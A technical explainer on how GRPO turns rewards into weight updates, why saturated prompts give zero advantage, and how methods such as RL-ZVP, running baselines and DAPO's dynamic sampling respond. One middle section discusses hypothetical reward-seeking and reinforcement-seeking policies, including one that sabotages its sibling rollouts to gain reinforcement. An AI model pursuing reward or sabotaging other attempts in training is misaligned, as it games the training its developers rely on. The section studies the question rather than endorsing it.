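# Saturated prompts and dynamic sampling: when success earns reward but no reinforcement

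## How training turns rewards into changes in the model

In language model training, a saturated prompt is a task on which nearly every answer the model gives earns the same score. Many training methods compare a model's answers to a task with one another and strengthen the better ones. When every answer succeeds, none is better, so the model can keep earning full marks without training making its behaviour any more likely. Everyday talk of "rewarding" a model obscures this because it uses one word for both the score an answer earns and the change that score causes in the model.

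### From a score to an update

In reinforcement learning, a model acts, something scores its behaviour, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Developers usually apply this to a language model that has already learned to predict text from a very large corpus. The model being trained is called the policy. It assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt, and its weights, often billions of numbers, determine those probabilities. The prompt is the text of the task, such as a competition maths problem. The policy responds by sampling a rollout, which is one complete answer or, for a model that uses tools, one complete sequence of actions. Sampling is random, so the same prompt can yield a correct solution on one try and an arithmetic slip on the next. The success rate, p, is the probability that the current policy succeeds on a given prompt.

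A grader then gives the rollout a number, the reward. Some graders are neural networks that imitate human judgements of quality. Others are short programs that compare the final answer with a known one and return 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

Policy-gradient methods turn these numbers into new weights. For a rollout y on a prompt x, the basic step is

Δθ = α · A · ∇ log π(y | x)

The symbol π(y | x) stands for the probability the policy gives the answer, θ for the weights and Δθ for the change in them. The gradient, ∇ log π(y | x), is the direction of weight change that raises the answer's log-probability fastest. The learning rate α is a small constant, and the advantage A is the rollout's reward measured against a reference level. A positive advantage moves the weights along the gradient and makes the answer more likely, a negative one moves them the opposite way, and an advantage of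 zero means the rollout contributes nothing to the change. Reinforcement is this change in the weights, and its sign and size depend on A.

*Part 3*, the policy optimisation chapter of OpenAI's Spinning Up course, uses a rule of calculus to explain the logarithm. Training aims to raise the expected reward, which is the sum over all possible answers of each answer's probability times its reward. There are too many possible answers to add up, but the derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, and substituting this turns the gradient of the sum into an average over answers that the policy samples. Dividing by the probability compensates for common answers turning up more often in the sample. The logarithm also turns the probability of a long answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities, into a sum, so each token (a word fragment that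 the model emits) contributes its own term to the update.

REINFORCE, the oldest version of the method, uses the raw reward in place of the A above. In *Lecture 6* of a Stanford course, Brunskill (2026) calls the resulting estimate "unbiased but very noisy" and lists a baseline among the remedies. A baseline is a number that the algorithm subtracts from the reward before multiplying by the gradient. It may depend on the prompt but not on the answer. Subtracting it does not change the average update, because the probabilities of all answers must add up to 1, so an equal push on every answer, weighted by how often each occurs, cancels out.

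A toy case shows the benefit of subtracting the average reward. A policy has only two possible answers to a prompt, one right and one wrong, and a single weight sets the log-odds between them. At a success rate of one half and a learning rate of 1, raw rewards produce a step of 0.5 after each success and no step after each failure, for an average of 0.25. If the average reward of 0.5 is subtracted first, a success moves the weight by 0.25 towards the right answer. A failure does the same, because moving away from the wrong answer means moving towards the right one. The average step is still 0.25, but the steps no longer vary. Real policies never get so clean a result, but the same principle applies.

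### Comparing an answer with its siblings

The remaining problem is where to get the baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm for language models, trains a second network to predict the reward. Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, point out that this network is typically about as large as the policy and costs memory and computation to match. It is also hard to train well, since the grader usually scores only the end of an answer while the network must make a prediction at every token. Their alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), drops the second network. It samples a group of G rollouts for the same prompt and uses the group's own average reward as the baseline. The advantage of rollout i is

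A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where r_i is its reward and std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The other rollouts in the group are its siblings. When the grader scores only the finished answer, every token of the rollout receives the same advantage, so a clumsy step in a correct solution gets as much encouragement as the decisive one.

Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each question, from a pool of about 144,000 questions, and raised their 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, uses the same advantage formula but samples 16 answers to each question. GRPO also has a clipping rule, which limits how far an update can shift a token's probability and still improve the training objective, and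 a penalty for drifting from a reference model. The penalty applies whatever the rewards are, but DAPO omits it.

If four rollouts in a group of eight succeed, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Each success then has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1.

If seven of the eight succeed instead, the mean rises to 0.875 and the standard deviation falls to about 0.331. Each success then has an advantage of 0.125 / 0.331 = +0.38, and the one failure has −0.875 / 0.331 = −2.65. The grader gives a success a reward of 1 in both groups, but a success in the second group gets little more than a third of the reinforcement. If the same answer were the only success and the other seven failed, its advantage would be +2.65.

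The standard deviation used for these figures divides the sum of squared deviations by eight. Some software divides by seven instead, which changes the second group's values to +0.35 and −2.47 but leaves their signs and ratio the same. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things the estimate depends on.

Under either convention, the advantages in a group sum to zero, because deviations from a mean sum to zero and dividing them all by the same number doesn't change that. For example, four times +1 and four times −1 cancel, as do seven times +0.378 and one times −2.646. The rollouts in a group therefore cannot all have positive advantages. If some rewards are above the mean, others are below it, and if all the rewards are the same, every advantage is zero.

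The eight advantages sum to zero, but the weight changes they produce do not have to, because eight different texts have eight different gradients. The policy learns from what remains after these are added up. Whatever the eight texts have in common cancels. If they all open with the same word, the upward and downward pushes on that word add up to zero. Before clipping, this cancellation is exact when every token carries equal weight, as in DAPO. The original GRPO divides each answer's push by its length, which leaves a remainder. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), a study of reinforcement-learning techniques for language models, similarly attributes the formula's usefulness to its emphasis on the differences among candidate answers to one prompt.

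Nathan Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a side effect of dividing by the standard deviation. When nearly all the answers to a question are right, or nearly all are wrong, the deviation is small and the advantages grow. That is why the single failure among seven successes has an advantage of −2.65 instead of −0.875. That group as a whole still pushes the model less than the evenly split one. The absolute values of its advantages add up to 5.3, compared with 8 for the group with four successes.

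The formula also discards the level and scale of the rewards. *DAPO* gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, which leaves the advantages in both worked groups unchanged. A grader that gave 100 for success and 99 for failure would also produce the same advantages, so a policy trained on it would receive far more total reward but learn only what it would have learned from ones and zeros.

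### Whether the policy ever receives the reward

The order of events in training helps distinguish reward from reinforcement. As Sam Ringer describes it in *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022), the model first acts, a reward function then scores the collected episodes, and gradient descent changes the weights to make the good actions more likely. The reward is computed after the rollout ends and is used in the update, but none of these steps requires showing it to the policy.

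Ringer contrasts this with the familiar picture of a dog that learns to sit because it likes biscuits. He suggests that a closer comparison is asking a hundred dogs to sit and breeding only from those that do. After enough generations the dogs sit on command, even though none was ever given a biscuit, so he prefers to speak of selection rather than incentives. The comparison is loose in one respect, because a breeder doesn't need to know what in a dog's brain produces sitting, whereas gradient descent computes which way to move each weight. Engineers can also choose to feed scores back to the model, for instance by writing earlier ones into the prompt, but the GRPO update does not depend on this.

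Ringer illustrates the consequences with CoinRun, a video game in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the coin was on the left instead, the agent kept running right. Reward had strengthened whatever behaviour reached the coin during training, and going right had reached it as reliably as going to the coin.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) proposes replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater". He imagines a trainer who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that were active beforehand, such as recognising rubbish and carrying it. If the robot had no thoughts about the button, the press can't strengthen them, so the robot has no particular reason to seize the button later. Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an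 agent that reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can't have both.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that pursue reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the environment, for example, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, but humans mostly pursue other things.

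Turner's essay describes how reward could become a goal. If an agent acts while thinking about how rewarding the result will be, the update strengthens that thought along with the act. He limits the argument to policy-gradient methods, the family to which GRPO belongs, and says that he has not analysed what prior training on text would change. This is a large gap for language models. The text they are trained on before the first update covers graders and reinforcement learning, so a thought such as "the grader will check this line" may be there to strengthen from the beginning.

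A model could learn to pursue reward without seeing it, just as people work for a posthumous reputation that they will never observe. The model would need a concept of reward and some expectation of what earns it, and it could have both without reading the reward value. Ringer makes the stronger claim that any goal the model learns will obviously be something other than reward because the model never sees reward, but this does not follow.

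### Two things a trained policy might pursue

Training might produce a reward-seeker, which chooses actions because it expects the grader to score them highly, or a reinforcement-seeker, which chooses actions because it expects the training update to make them more likely. Both are hypotheses about how a policy chooses actions, and neither requires conscious desire or explicit calculation. Many policies would fit neither description, such as one that solves problems simply because training strengthened problem-solving.

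Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from an AI safety organisation about motives that training might favour, draws a closely related distinction. One type it describes, the "return-on-the-action seeker", pursues high reinforcement for each individual action. The essay equates reinforcement with return, the discounted sum of the rewards that follow an action. When the only reward comes at the end, return and reward coincide, and the essay concludes that this seeker behaves exactly like one that pursues reward.

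That conclusion needs qualifying under GRPO, because the update multiplies a rollout's gradient by its advantage, which depends on its siblings, the other attempts at the same input. The essay's appendix describes a closer case, a "zero-sum" seeker that wants a high reward relative to those other attempts. A rollout that successfully sabotaged its siblings would gain reinforcement without scoring any higher itself.

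If its siblings' results are held fixed, a rollout in a mixed group satisfies both a reward-seeker and a reinforcement-seeker by succeeding. In a group with seven successes and one failure, each success gets a reward of 1 and an advantage of +0.38, while the failure gets a reward of 0 and an advantage of −2.65. The two motives can diverge on a task that the policy has mastered, because success still earns the full reward but isn't reinforced when all the siblings succeed too. A reward-seeker still has just as much reason to succeed. Would a reinforcement-seeker stop caring whether it succeeds, or would it prefer groups in which some rollouts fail? If it acted on that preference, would training preserve the preference or remove it?

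## What happens when every answer in a group gets the same reward

Suppose all G rollouts in a group succeed and earn the same reward r. The mean reward is also r, so the numerator of each rollout's advantage is r − r = 0. The standard deviation in the denominator is also 0, because the rewards do not vary.

Zero divided by zero has no defined value, so software needs a rule for it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, follow standard GRPO implementations and set the advantage to zero. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, instead write the formula with a small constant δ in the denominator:

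A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / (std(r_1, …, r_G) + δ)

A uniform group then gives 0/δ, which is also zero. Either rule therefore multiplies the gradient of every token in the group by zero, which removes the part of the update that depends on reward.

The result does not depend on r. Eight perfect answers all get an advantage of zero, and so do eight completely wrong answers or eight that each earn half marks. Such a zero-variance group gives the model nothing to learn from, whereas in a mixed group the updates from different answers only partly cancel.

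### How often a group comes out uniform

The policy samples the rollouts in a group independently, so if it succeeds with probability p on each, all G succeed with probability p^G.

| Success rate p | All succeed, G = 8 | All succeed, G = 16 | All succeed, G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.4% | below 0.01% | effectively 0% |
| 0.90 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 85% | 53% |

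The probability that every answer fails follows the same formula with 1 − p in place of p, so a policy that solves a problem once in a hundred tries fails all eight attempts 92% of the time.

Saturation is therefore a matter of degree. With groups of eight, a policy that succeeds 95% of the time gets no reinforcement from about two-thirds of its groups. At a success rate of 99%, only about one group in thirteen contains a failure and produces an update, and that update is lopsided. A lone failure among G rollouts has an advantage of −√(G − 1), which is −2.65 in a group of eight and −3.87 in a group of sixteen.

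Larger groups are more likely to include a rare failure, but they need proportionally more rollouts. *DeepSeekMath* samples 64 answers per question. At a 90% success rate, only about one in a thousand groups of that size would have the same reward for every answer, compared with almost half of groups of eight.

### Measured shares in real runs

Yu and colleagues examined the logs of a standard GRPO run on the MATH problems with eight rollouts per group. Of 16,882 recorded steps, 9,922 (58.8%) had zero reward variance, and those groups contained more than 46 million tokens. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.0% in the middle and 61.8% late. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, saw a steeper rise when they trained Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, on competition maths with access to a Python interpreter. The proportion of GRPO's samples in uniform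 groups went from roughly 60% to over 80%.

The share of groups with uniform rewards can rise or fall during training. Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, measured shares from 30% to 99% of a batch across two runs, and the direction depended on how hard the problems were for the model at the start. A 1.7-billion-parameter model on MATH produced more uniform groups as training went on because it solved more problems on every attempt. An 8-billion-parameter model on the harder DAPO problems began by solving fewer than 5% of each batch, so nearly all its early groups were uniform failures, and the share fell as it improved.

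Training on long tasks with many actions starts with even fewer successes. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled groups of rollouts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model in *TRCA*, 96.5% of the rollouts failed, and 85.6% of the groups had no successes.

The share of uniform groups can also stay flat while the mix of correct and wrong groups within it changes. In *Where RLOO Stops on Countdown*, a student project for a Stanford course, Gupta trained a model with half a billion parameters to combine three or four given integers into a target number. The training algorithm, RLOO, compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group, so the difference is zero in a uniform group here too. A correct answer earned 1, a readable but wrong one 0.1, and an unreadable one 0. The share of uniform groups stayed at about 28% throughout the 100 training steps. At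 the start, nearly all of these groups contained only readable but wrong answers, and by the end 84% of them contained only correct answers. This is one small model on one task, but it shows why the share of uniform groups alone is a poor measure of mastery.

The clearest evidence about mastered prompts comes from training on tool use, where the model must call the right software function with the right arguments. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that only around 20% of prompts produced mixed rewards in each of two runs, even though they had filtered the training data beforehand. For most of training, if every rollout for a prompt was correct in one pass through the data, the chance that all would be correct again in the next pass was above 80% for single-turn tasks and above 90% for multi-turn tasks. With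 groups of eight, those chances would correspond to per-rollout success rates of about 97% and 99%. *EchoRL* also describes a growing fraction of prompts on which every rollout succeeds, and argues that some of those rollouts still contain something worth learning.

These are mostly small open models working on mathematics or function calls, and the figures would change with a different choice of problems. Still, in several of these runs, groups in which every answer got the same reward made up more than half of the training data. Where the model was improving on problems within its reach, a growing share of those groups contained only successful answers.

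### What can still change the policy on such a prompt

An advantage of zero removes only the reward-driven part of the update, and many training set-ups have other parts. The most common is the KL penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. In the form that GRPO uses, the penalty on a token is

x − log x − 1

where x is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. The penalty is zero when the two agree. If training has doubled the token's probability, x is 0.5, and the penalty pushes that probability back down with a strength of β(1 − x), where β is the penalty's coefficient. At a typical β of 0.001 this comes to 0.0005, whereas a success in a group with seven successes and one failure pushes upward with a strength of 0.38. The penalty is weak by comparison, but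 in a uniform group nothing opposes it, and it pulls towards a model that may have solved the task less often.

An entropy bonus has a similar effect. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over possible next tokens, and some developers add a small multiple of it to the training objective to keep the policy exploring. Gupta's run used both an entropy bonus and a KL penalty, each with a coefficient of 0.001. On a mastered prompt, the bonus shifts probability from the policy's most likely tokens to the alternatives. Neither the bonus nor the penalty depends on whether the answer was right, so both can gradually weaken a skill that reward no longer reinforces.

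A second reward term has a much larger effect. Suppose eight answers are all correct and the grader deducts 0.01 points from the four longest. Because GRPO discards the scale of the rewards, scores of 1.00 and 0.99 produce advantages of +1 and −1, the same as in a group with four successes and four failures. The deduction has little influence when correctness varies within the group, but when every answer is correct, it alone determines the advantages, and the four longer answers become less likely even though they are correct.

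In *SCOPE-RL*, Liu and colleagues use this effect deliberately. In the second stage of their training, a wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns a score for the quality of its reasoning. A separate language model labels each step as useful, mechanical, redundant, a reversal or an error. The score is the proportion of useful steps, reduced by penalties for the other kinds and by a factor that falls slowly as the number of steps grows. Eight correct answers will rarely get the same score. With training problems from the DAPO set, this stage cut the average response from 6,948 tokens to 5,815, while accuracy rose slightly from 65.9% to 66.4%. The model already had most of its accuracy, so this stage mainly changed how it answered.

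The same approach works when every rollout in a group fails. Zhang and colleagues set the outcome advantage to zero for these groups and train on rewards for individual steps, such as finding relevant information or completing part of the task. Human annotators and a language-model judge had found that 72.2% of the actions in failed rollouts were informative in this sense.

All prompts share one set of weights, so an update from one can change the answers to another. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, reports the effects of training a model on one problem at a time. Training on an easy or medium problem usually preserved or improved accuracy on test problems the model had not trained on, but training on one hard geometry problem lowered it. The grader had rewarded an answer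 to that problem that stated the correct number with no reasoning, and training amplified that habit. Over 58 steps, the average response shrank from 510.7 tokens to 45.7, and accuracy on a 500-problem test set fell from 65.0% to 48.4%. The newly failed problems probably include some that the model used to solve reliably.

If spillover or a penalty weakens a mastered skill, reinforcement resumes automatically as long as the prompt stays in the training data. If the success rate falls from 99% to 90%, the chance that a group of eight answers contains a failure rises from 8% to 57%.

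### An experiment on problems that never vary

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* also tests the effect of training only on uniform groups. The researchers sampled 512 answers to each problem from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, and kept the 190 problems on which the answers were either all correct or all wrong. They compared training on this set, which they called Zero-Variance MATH, with training on ordinary MATH, and tracked the average advantage, the divergence from the reference model and the accuracy of single answers. Their standard GRPO setting used groups of eight and a KL coefficient of 0.001.

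On Zero-Variance MATH, the advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the remaining update. The researchers conclude that such problems mainly keep the policy near its reference model and do not improve its ability, so they excluded these problems from later experiments.

The selection rule made the vanishing advantage almost inevitable. A problem with a 99% success rate has only a 0.6% chance of producing 512 successes in a row, so the all-success problems that were selected must have had success rates much closer to 1. At 99.9%, fewer than 1 in 100 groups of eight answers would contain both successes and failures. The experiment is more useful as a check that nothing else in the GRPO update was training the model than as evidence about mastery, because the set includes both problems that the model always solved and problems that it never solved.

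It also describes an extreme that few prompts reach. Only 190 of the 12,500 problems in a collection passed the test, yet more than half the groups in the MATH run that Yu and colleagues logged were uniform. The two runs may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that most uniform groups come from prompts that would show some variation if the policy sampled more answers.

Another result from *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* supports this reading. Training on an "easy" subset, problems on which all eight sampled answers had been correct, still steadily improved accuracy on the test benchmarks, though by less than training on medium problems. Eight correct answers out of eight is weak evidence that a model has nothing left to learn from a prompt, though 512 out of 512 is strong evidence.

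### Restoring a signal inside the group

When every rollout in a group gets the same reward, each one's advantage is zero because rollouts are compared only with one another. A developer can restore reinforcement for these groups by using some other standard, as Le and colleagues do with a method they call RL-ZVP (reinforcement learning with zero-variance prompts).

The algorithm first checks the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If it is above zero, the update is ordinary GRPO. If it is zero, the sign of the advantage comes from correctness alone, positive for a group of successes and negative for a group of failures. The size comes from the entropy H_t of the policy's prediction at each token t, so different tokens in one answer receive different advantages:

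All correct: A_t = α · H_t

All wrong: A_t = −α · (H_max − H_t)

Here α is a scaling factor, not the learning rate, and H_max is the highest entropy at any token in that answer. The gradient calculation treats the entropy as a constant, so the update does not directly optimize it.

Suppose α is 0.1. In a correct answer, a token where the policy gave several continuations similar probabilities might have an entropy of 2 and receive +0.2, while one that completes a familiar phrase might have an entropy of 0.01 and receive +0.001. In a wrong answer whose highest entropy is also 2, the high-entropy token receives 0 and the low-entropy token receives −0.199. The rationale is that high-entropy tokens tend to be the connecting words and branching points that set a solution's direction. The method reinforces these choices in correct answers and doesn't penalize them in wrong ones, so the model can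 try the same branch again.

Reinforcement under this rule fades as the policy becomes more deterministic, possibly long after its success rate has stopped rising. A policy that always succeeds still receives sizeable positive advantages if its solutions vary, but almost none if it always produces the same memorised solution.

Le and colleagues compared RL-ZVP with GRPO on six mathematics benchmarks. RL-ZVP raised average accuracy from 31.1% to 33.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 49.9% to 55.1% for the 8-billion-parameter one. The largest single gain was 8.61 points. The larger model gained partly because its accuracy climbed smoothly under RL-ZVP, whereas under GRPO it dropped sharply during the first 200 updates, when every answer failed in almost every group.

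A breakdown on the smaller model is more informative about mastered prompts. On three of the benchmarks, GRPO averaged 46.8% and full RL-ZVP 49.9%. Removing the signal from all-correct groups lowered the average to 47.3%, so most of the gain depended on reinforcing successes in groups with no failures. Replacing the full method's entropy term with a flat +1 or −1 lowered the average to 46.9%, hardly better than GRPO, so the benefit came from choosing which tokens to reward rather than from simply rewarding success again.

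The result also depends heavily on α. At 0.05 the average was 46.8%, the same as GRPO's, and at 0.3 it was a lower 45.8%. A method that works only within a narrow range needs testing by other groups. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) adds RL-ZVP to a GRPO pipeline for models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters and reports text-benchmark averages of 29.0 and 47.5, up from 25.2 and 45.3 before training. Those gains include whatever ordinary GRPO contributed, so they show that RL-ZVP is compatible with successful training but not how much it contributed.

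*Beyond Entropy* (2026) ran a cleaner test by training only on zero-advantage groups, which give GRPO no reward signal. Its method, CPO, replaces entropy with an estimate, at each token, of how likely the answer is to be correct, and it beat RL-ZVP by 3.2% on average in this setting. If that result holds up, entropy is a useful guide to which tokens matter, but not the best one.

EP-GRPO also takes the advantage's sign from the raw reward in a uniform group, but bases its size on how far the policy has diverged from the reference model. In groups where every answer fails, LENS penalises an answer more heavily the more confident the model was in it. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) keeps the advantage formula and uses each prompt's history to adjust the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are. More random sampling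 makes a mastered prompt produce some failures again, so comparing rewards within the group gives nonzero advantages.

### A running baseline for each prompt

Xu and Ding do away with the group. Their method, Single-stream Policy Optimization, samples one answer per prompt and compares its reward with an estimate, built up over earlier visits, of how often the policy succeeds on that prompt. The advantage before any normalisation is

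A = r − v

where v is the estimate from before the current answer. Because v does not depend on the answer, subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged, as with any such baseline.

The estimate comes from two running counts, one of successes and one of failures. After each answer, the algorithm shrinks both counts by multiplying them by a factor ρ, adds 1 to the count that matches the new result, and divides the success count by the total. The factor ρ is smaller when the policy has changed more since its last answer to the prompt, so results that no longer describe the current policy count for less. The starting estimate comes from eight initial answers.

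For example, suppose the counts are 9 successes and 1 failure, and ρ is 0.9. The estimate is 0.9, so another success has an advantage of +0.1. The counts then become 9.1 and 0.9, the estimate rises to 0.91, and the next success has an advantage of +0.09. After twenty straight successes, another success would have an advantage of only about +0.012, while a failure would have an advantage of almost −0.99. This scheme therefore still reinforces success on a mastered prompt, but by less each time.

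Xu and Ding's measurements match this pattern. Advantages within 0.0001 of zero stayed rare throughout training. The share within 0.02 of zero grew as the estimates improved, but it stayed far below the share of GRPO's samples that fell in uniform groups. Xu and Ding describe these small advantages as a sign of accurate prediction, in contrast to the signal GRPO loses in uniform groups.

Before the update, the algorithm also subtracts the average advantage of the whole batch and divides by the batch's standard deviation. This compares each answer with answers to other prompts rather than with other answers to the same prompt. If the policy is improving, rewards tend to exceed the old estimates, so the batch average is slightly positive. A success with an advantage of +0.02 in a batch that averages +0.05 ends up below zero, and the update makes it a little less likely.

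The algorithm also samples mastered prompts less often. It gives each prompt a sampling weight of √(v(1 − v)) + 0.05, which is 0.55 for a prompt the policy solves half the time and about 0.15 for one it solves 99% of the time.

Across five competition benchmarks, the most common of 32 answers was right 63.8% of the time with this method and 60.4% with GRPO. The average accuracy of individual answers was nearly the same, at 56.0% against 55.7% for GRPO, and on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, it was lower, at 74.9% against 77.6%. The method also changes the normalisation and the choice of prompts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the running baseline. It does show that a model can train at least as well without the zeros that groups produce when every answer gets the same reward.

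### Where the zero comes from

The table sets these rules side by side for a success whose siblings, if it has any, all succeed too.

| Rule | Baseline | Advantage of the success |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE with raw rewards | none | +1 |
| GRPO | mean of the group | 0 |
| RLOO | mean of the siblings | 0 |
| Single-stream Policy Optimization | running estimate, here 0.9 | +0.1 before batch normalisation |
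| RL-ZVP | none when the group is uniform | α times the entropy at each token |

The answer and its reward are the same in every row. In GRPO, a success on a mastered task goes unreinforced because GRPO takes its baseline from the same batch of answers it is scoring. Reinforcement learning in general does not require this.

The choice affects the policy's average update less than the table might suggest. Suppose the toy policy with two possible answers now has a success rate of 95%. With raw rewards, each success moves the weight 0.05 towards the right answer and each failure leaves it unchanged, so the average step is 0.0475. With a baseline of 0.95, a success moves the weight only 0.0025, but a failure moves it about 0.90 in the same direction, so the average step is still 0.0475. Successes account for all of the average improvement with raw rewards, but only 5% of it with the baseline.

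GRPO takes this shift to its limit. When the model almost always answers a prompt correctly, all the reward-driven learning happens in the few groups that contain a failure. The learning in those groups makes up for the groups that contribute nothing, although dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the steps.

If the policy always succeeds, the average update from a binary reward is zero even with raw rewards, because equal pushes on all possible answers cancel. They do not cancel in any particular sample, so the sampled answers gain a little probability at the expense of correct answers that were not sampled. The policy drifts, but its success rate cannot rise any further. With a running baseline, the advantage of each success shrinks towards zero as an accurate estimate of the success rate converges to 1. With a group of eight, the advantages can reach zero much sooner,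 because all eight answers can succeed by luck while the policy still fails one time in ten.

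## How dynamic sampling discards these groups, and what that changes

GRPO keeps uniform groups in the batch even though they add nothing to the reward-driven update. If 60% of the groups in a batch of 512 are uniform, the policy learns from only about 205 prompts. Dynamic sampling replaces the uniform groups with mixed groups from other prompts, so the policy always learns from 512 prompts.

### Filling the batch

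*DAPO* gives the procedure as a loop:

1. Sample a batch of prompts and freeze a copy of the current policy.
2. Use the frozen copy to sample 16 rollouts for each prompt.
3. Grade every rollout.
4. Discard each group whose 16 answers are all correct or all wrong, and put the other groups in a buffer.
5. If the buffer holds fewer than 512 groups, return to step 1.
6. Otherwise, compute the advantages and update the policy.

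The weights stay fixed until step 6, so every group in a buffer comes from the same policy, however many rounds the buffer takes to fill. A full buffer holds 8,192 answers, which DAPO splits into 16 mini-batches, taking one gradient step on each.

The number of rollouts needed to fill one buffer depends on how many groups survive. If 40% survive, the loop needs 1,280 prompts and 20,480 rollouts. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) note in *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* that DAPO's released configuration generates answers to 1,536 prompts at a time. One round is then enough if at least a third of the groups survive.

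DAPO introduced the filter because the number of prompts with perfect accuracy kept rising during training. This left fewer prompts in each batch that had any effect, which weakened the gradient and made it noisier. DAPO also argues that the extra sampling need not slow training much. When a system waits for all its answers before updating, the few longest account for most of the wait, so generating more answers alongside them adds less delay than their number suggests.

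Their main evidence, from March 2025, is a sequence of results for Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model with 32 billion parameters. Each configuration adds one technique to the previous one. Plain GRPO averaged 30% accuracy on AIME 2024 over 32 attempts at each problem. Ignoring answers cut off at the length limit raised this to 36%, and a looser upper clipping limit raised it to 38%. A gradual penalty for overlong answers brought it to 41%, and weighting every token equally brought it to 42%. Dynamic sampling, added last, raised it to 50%, the largest gain in the sequence.

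The AIME test set has only 30 problems, so eight percentage points amount to between two and three problems. Dynamic sampling was also added after the other four techniques, and it might have added more or less to plain GRPO.

### Why the average update keeps its direction

DAPO's filter does not steer training towards prompts of medium difficulty when it removes the easiest and hardest groups, because those groups were already contributing nothing.

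Suppose training draws prompt x with probability d(x), and a group for that prompt is mixed with probability s(x). For a binary reward, s(x) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. Let h(x) be the average gradient from the prompt's mixed groups. Uniform groups contribute zero, so GRPO's average update per group is

U = Σ d(x) · s(x) · h(x)

where the sum runs over all prompts. With the filter, prompt x supplies a fraction d(x) · s(x) / S of the groups in the buffer, where S is the survival rate across all prompts. The average update becomes

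Σ [d(x) · s(x) / S] · h(x) = U / S

This points in the same direction as U and is longer by a factor of 1/S. If 40% of groups survive, it is 2.5 times as long.

Even the gradient's extra length may matter little, because DAPO trains with AdamW, which divides each weight's step by a running measure of its recent gradients' size. This cancels most of any steady change in scale. The more lasting benefit is a less noisy gradient estimate, since averaging over 512 informative groups instead of 205 reduces the random error relative to the signal by a factor of about √2.5, or 1.6.

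A plain GRPO batch of 1,280 prompts would have much the same effect, since it would contain about 512 mixed groups and use the same 20,480 rollouts. Dynamic sampling therefore works like automatically increasing the batch size as prompts saturate, and a fair test would give plain GRPO the same number of rollouts.

### When the direction does change

The argument assumes that every surviving group counts equally, as in DAPO's written objective. Some software divides by the number of tokens in the whole batch instead, which gives groups with long answers more weight. But this happens with or without the filter, so in a large batch the filter still changes little except the common divisor.

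All the groups must also come from one snapshot of the policy. DAPO meets this condition while it fills the buffer, but the gradient steps then change the policy. From the second mini-batch onwards, DAPO corrects for the difference between the old and new probabilities and clips large changes. The equality is exact for the first of the sixteen gradient steps and approximate for the rest.

The argument fails if the loss includes a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, because that term still acts on uniform groups. Discarding those groups limits the term to prompts with mixed results. DAPO uses neither, so a mastered prompt that it discards has no direct effect on the weights.

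DAPO's length penalty creates another exception, because the filter counts correct answers without checking whether their rewards are equal. The penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and rises linearly to one point at 20,480, so a correct answer of 17,408 tokens scores 0.75. If the other 15 answers in its group are correct and short enough to score 1, GRPO would penalise the longer answer as heavily as a lone failure. DAPO discards the group because all 16 answers are correct, which removes pressure towards shorter answers on mastered prompts.

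### Redrawing the same prompt

DAPO's algorithm drops a group whose results are all the same and samples more prompts. Xu and Ding instead describe it as resampling the same prompt until its results are mixed. The difference matters because, unlike dropping the group, resampling the same prompt changes the direction of the average update.

If the policy redraws whole groups until one is mixed, every prompt it starts on supplies exactly one mixed group. The average update is then

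Σ d(x) · h(x)

The factor s(x) has disappeared. Compared with GRPO, this multiplies the weight of each prompt by

1 / (1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G)

With groups of 16, the multiplier is 1.0 at a success rate of 50%, about 6.7 at 99% and about 63 at 99.9%. Redrawing therefore increases a prompt's share of the training more as its success rate approaches 100%.

The table gives the expected make-up of a batch of 512 groups of 16 if the policy solves half the training prompts 50% of the time and the other half 99% of the time.

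| Rule | Mixed groups from 50% prompts | Mixed groups from 99% prompts | Rollouts generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no filter | 256 | 38 | 8,192 |
| Discard and refill (DAPO) | 446 | 66 | about 14,300 |
| Redraw the same prompt | 256 | 256 | about 31,700 |

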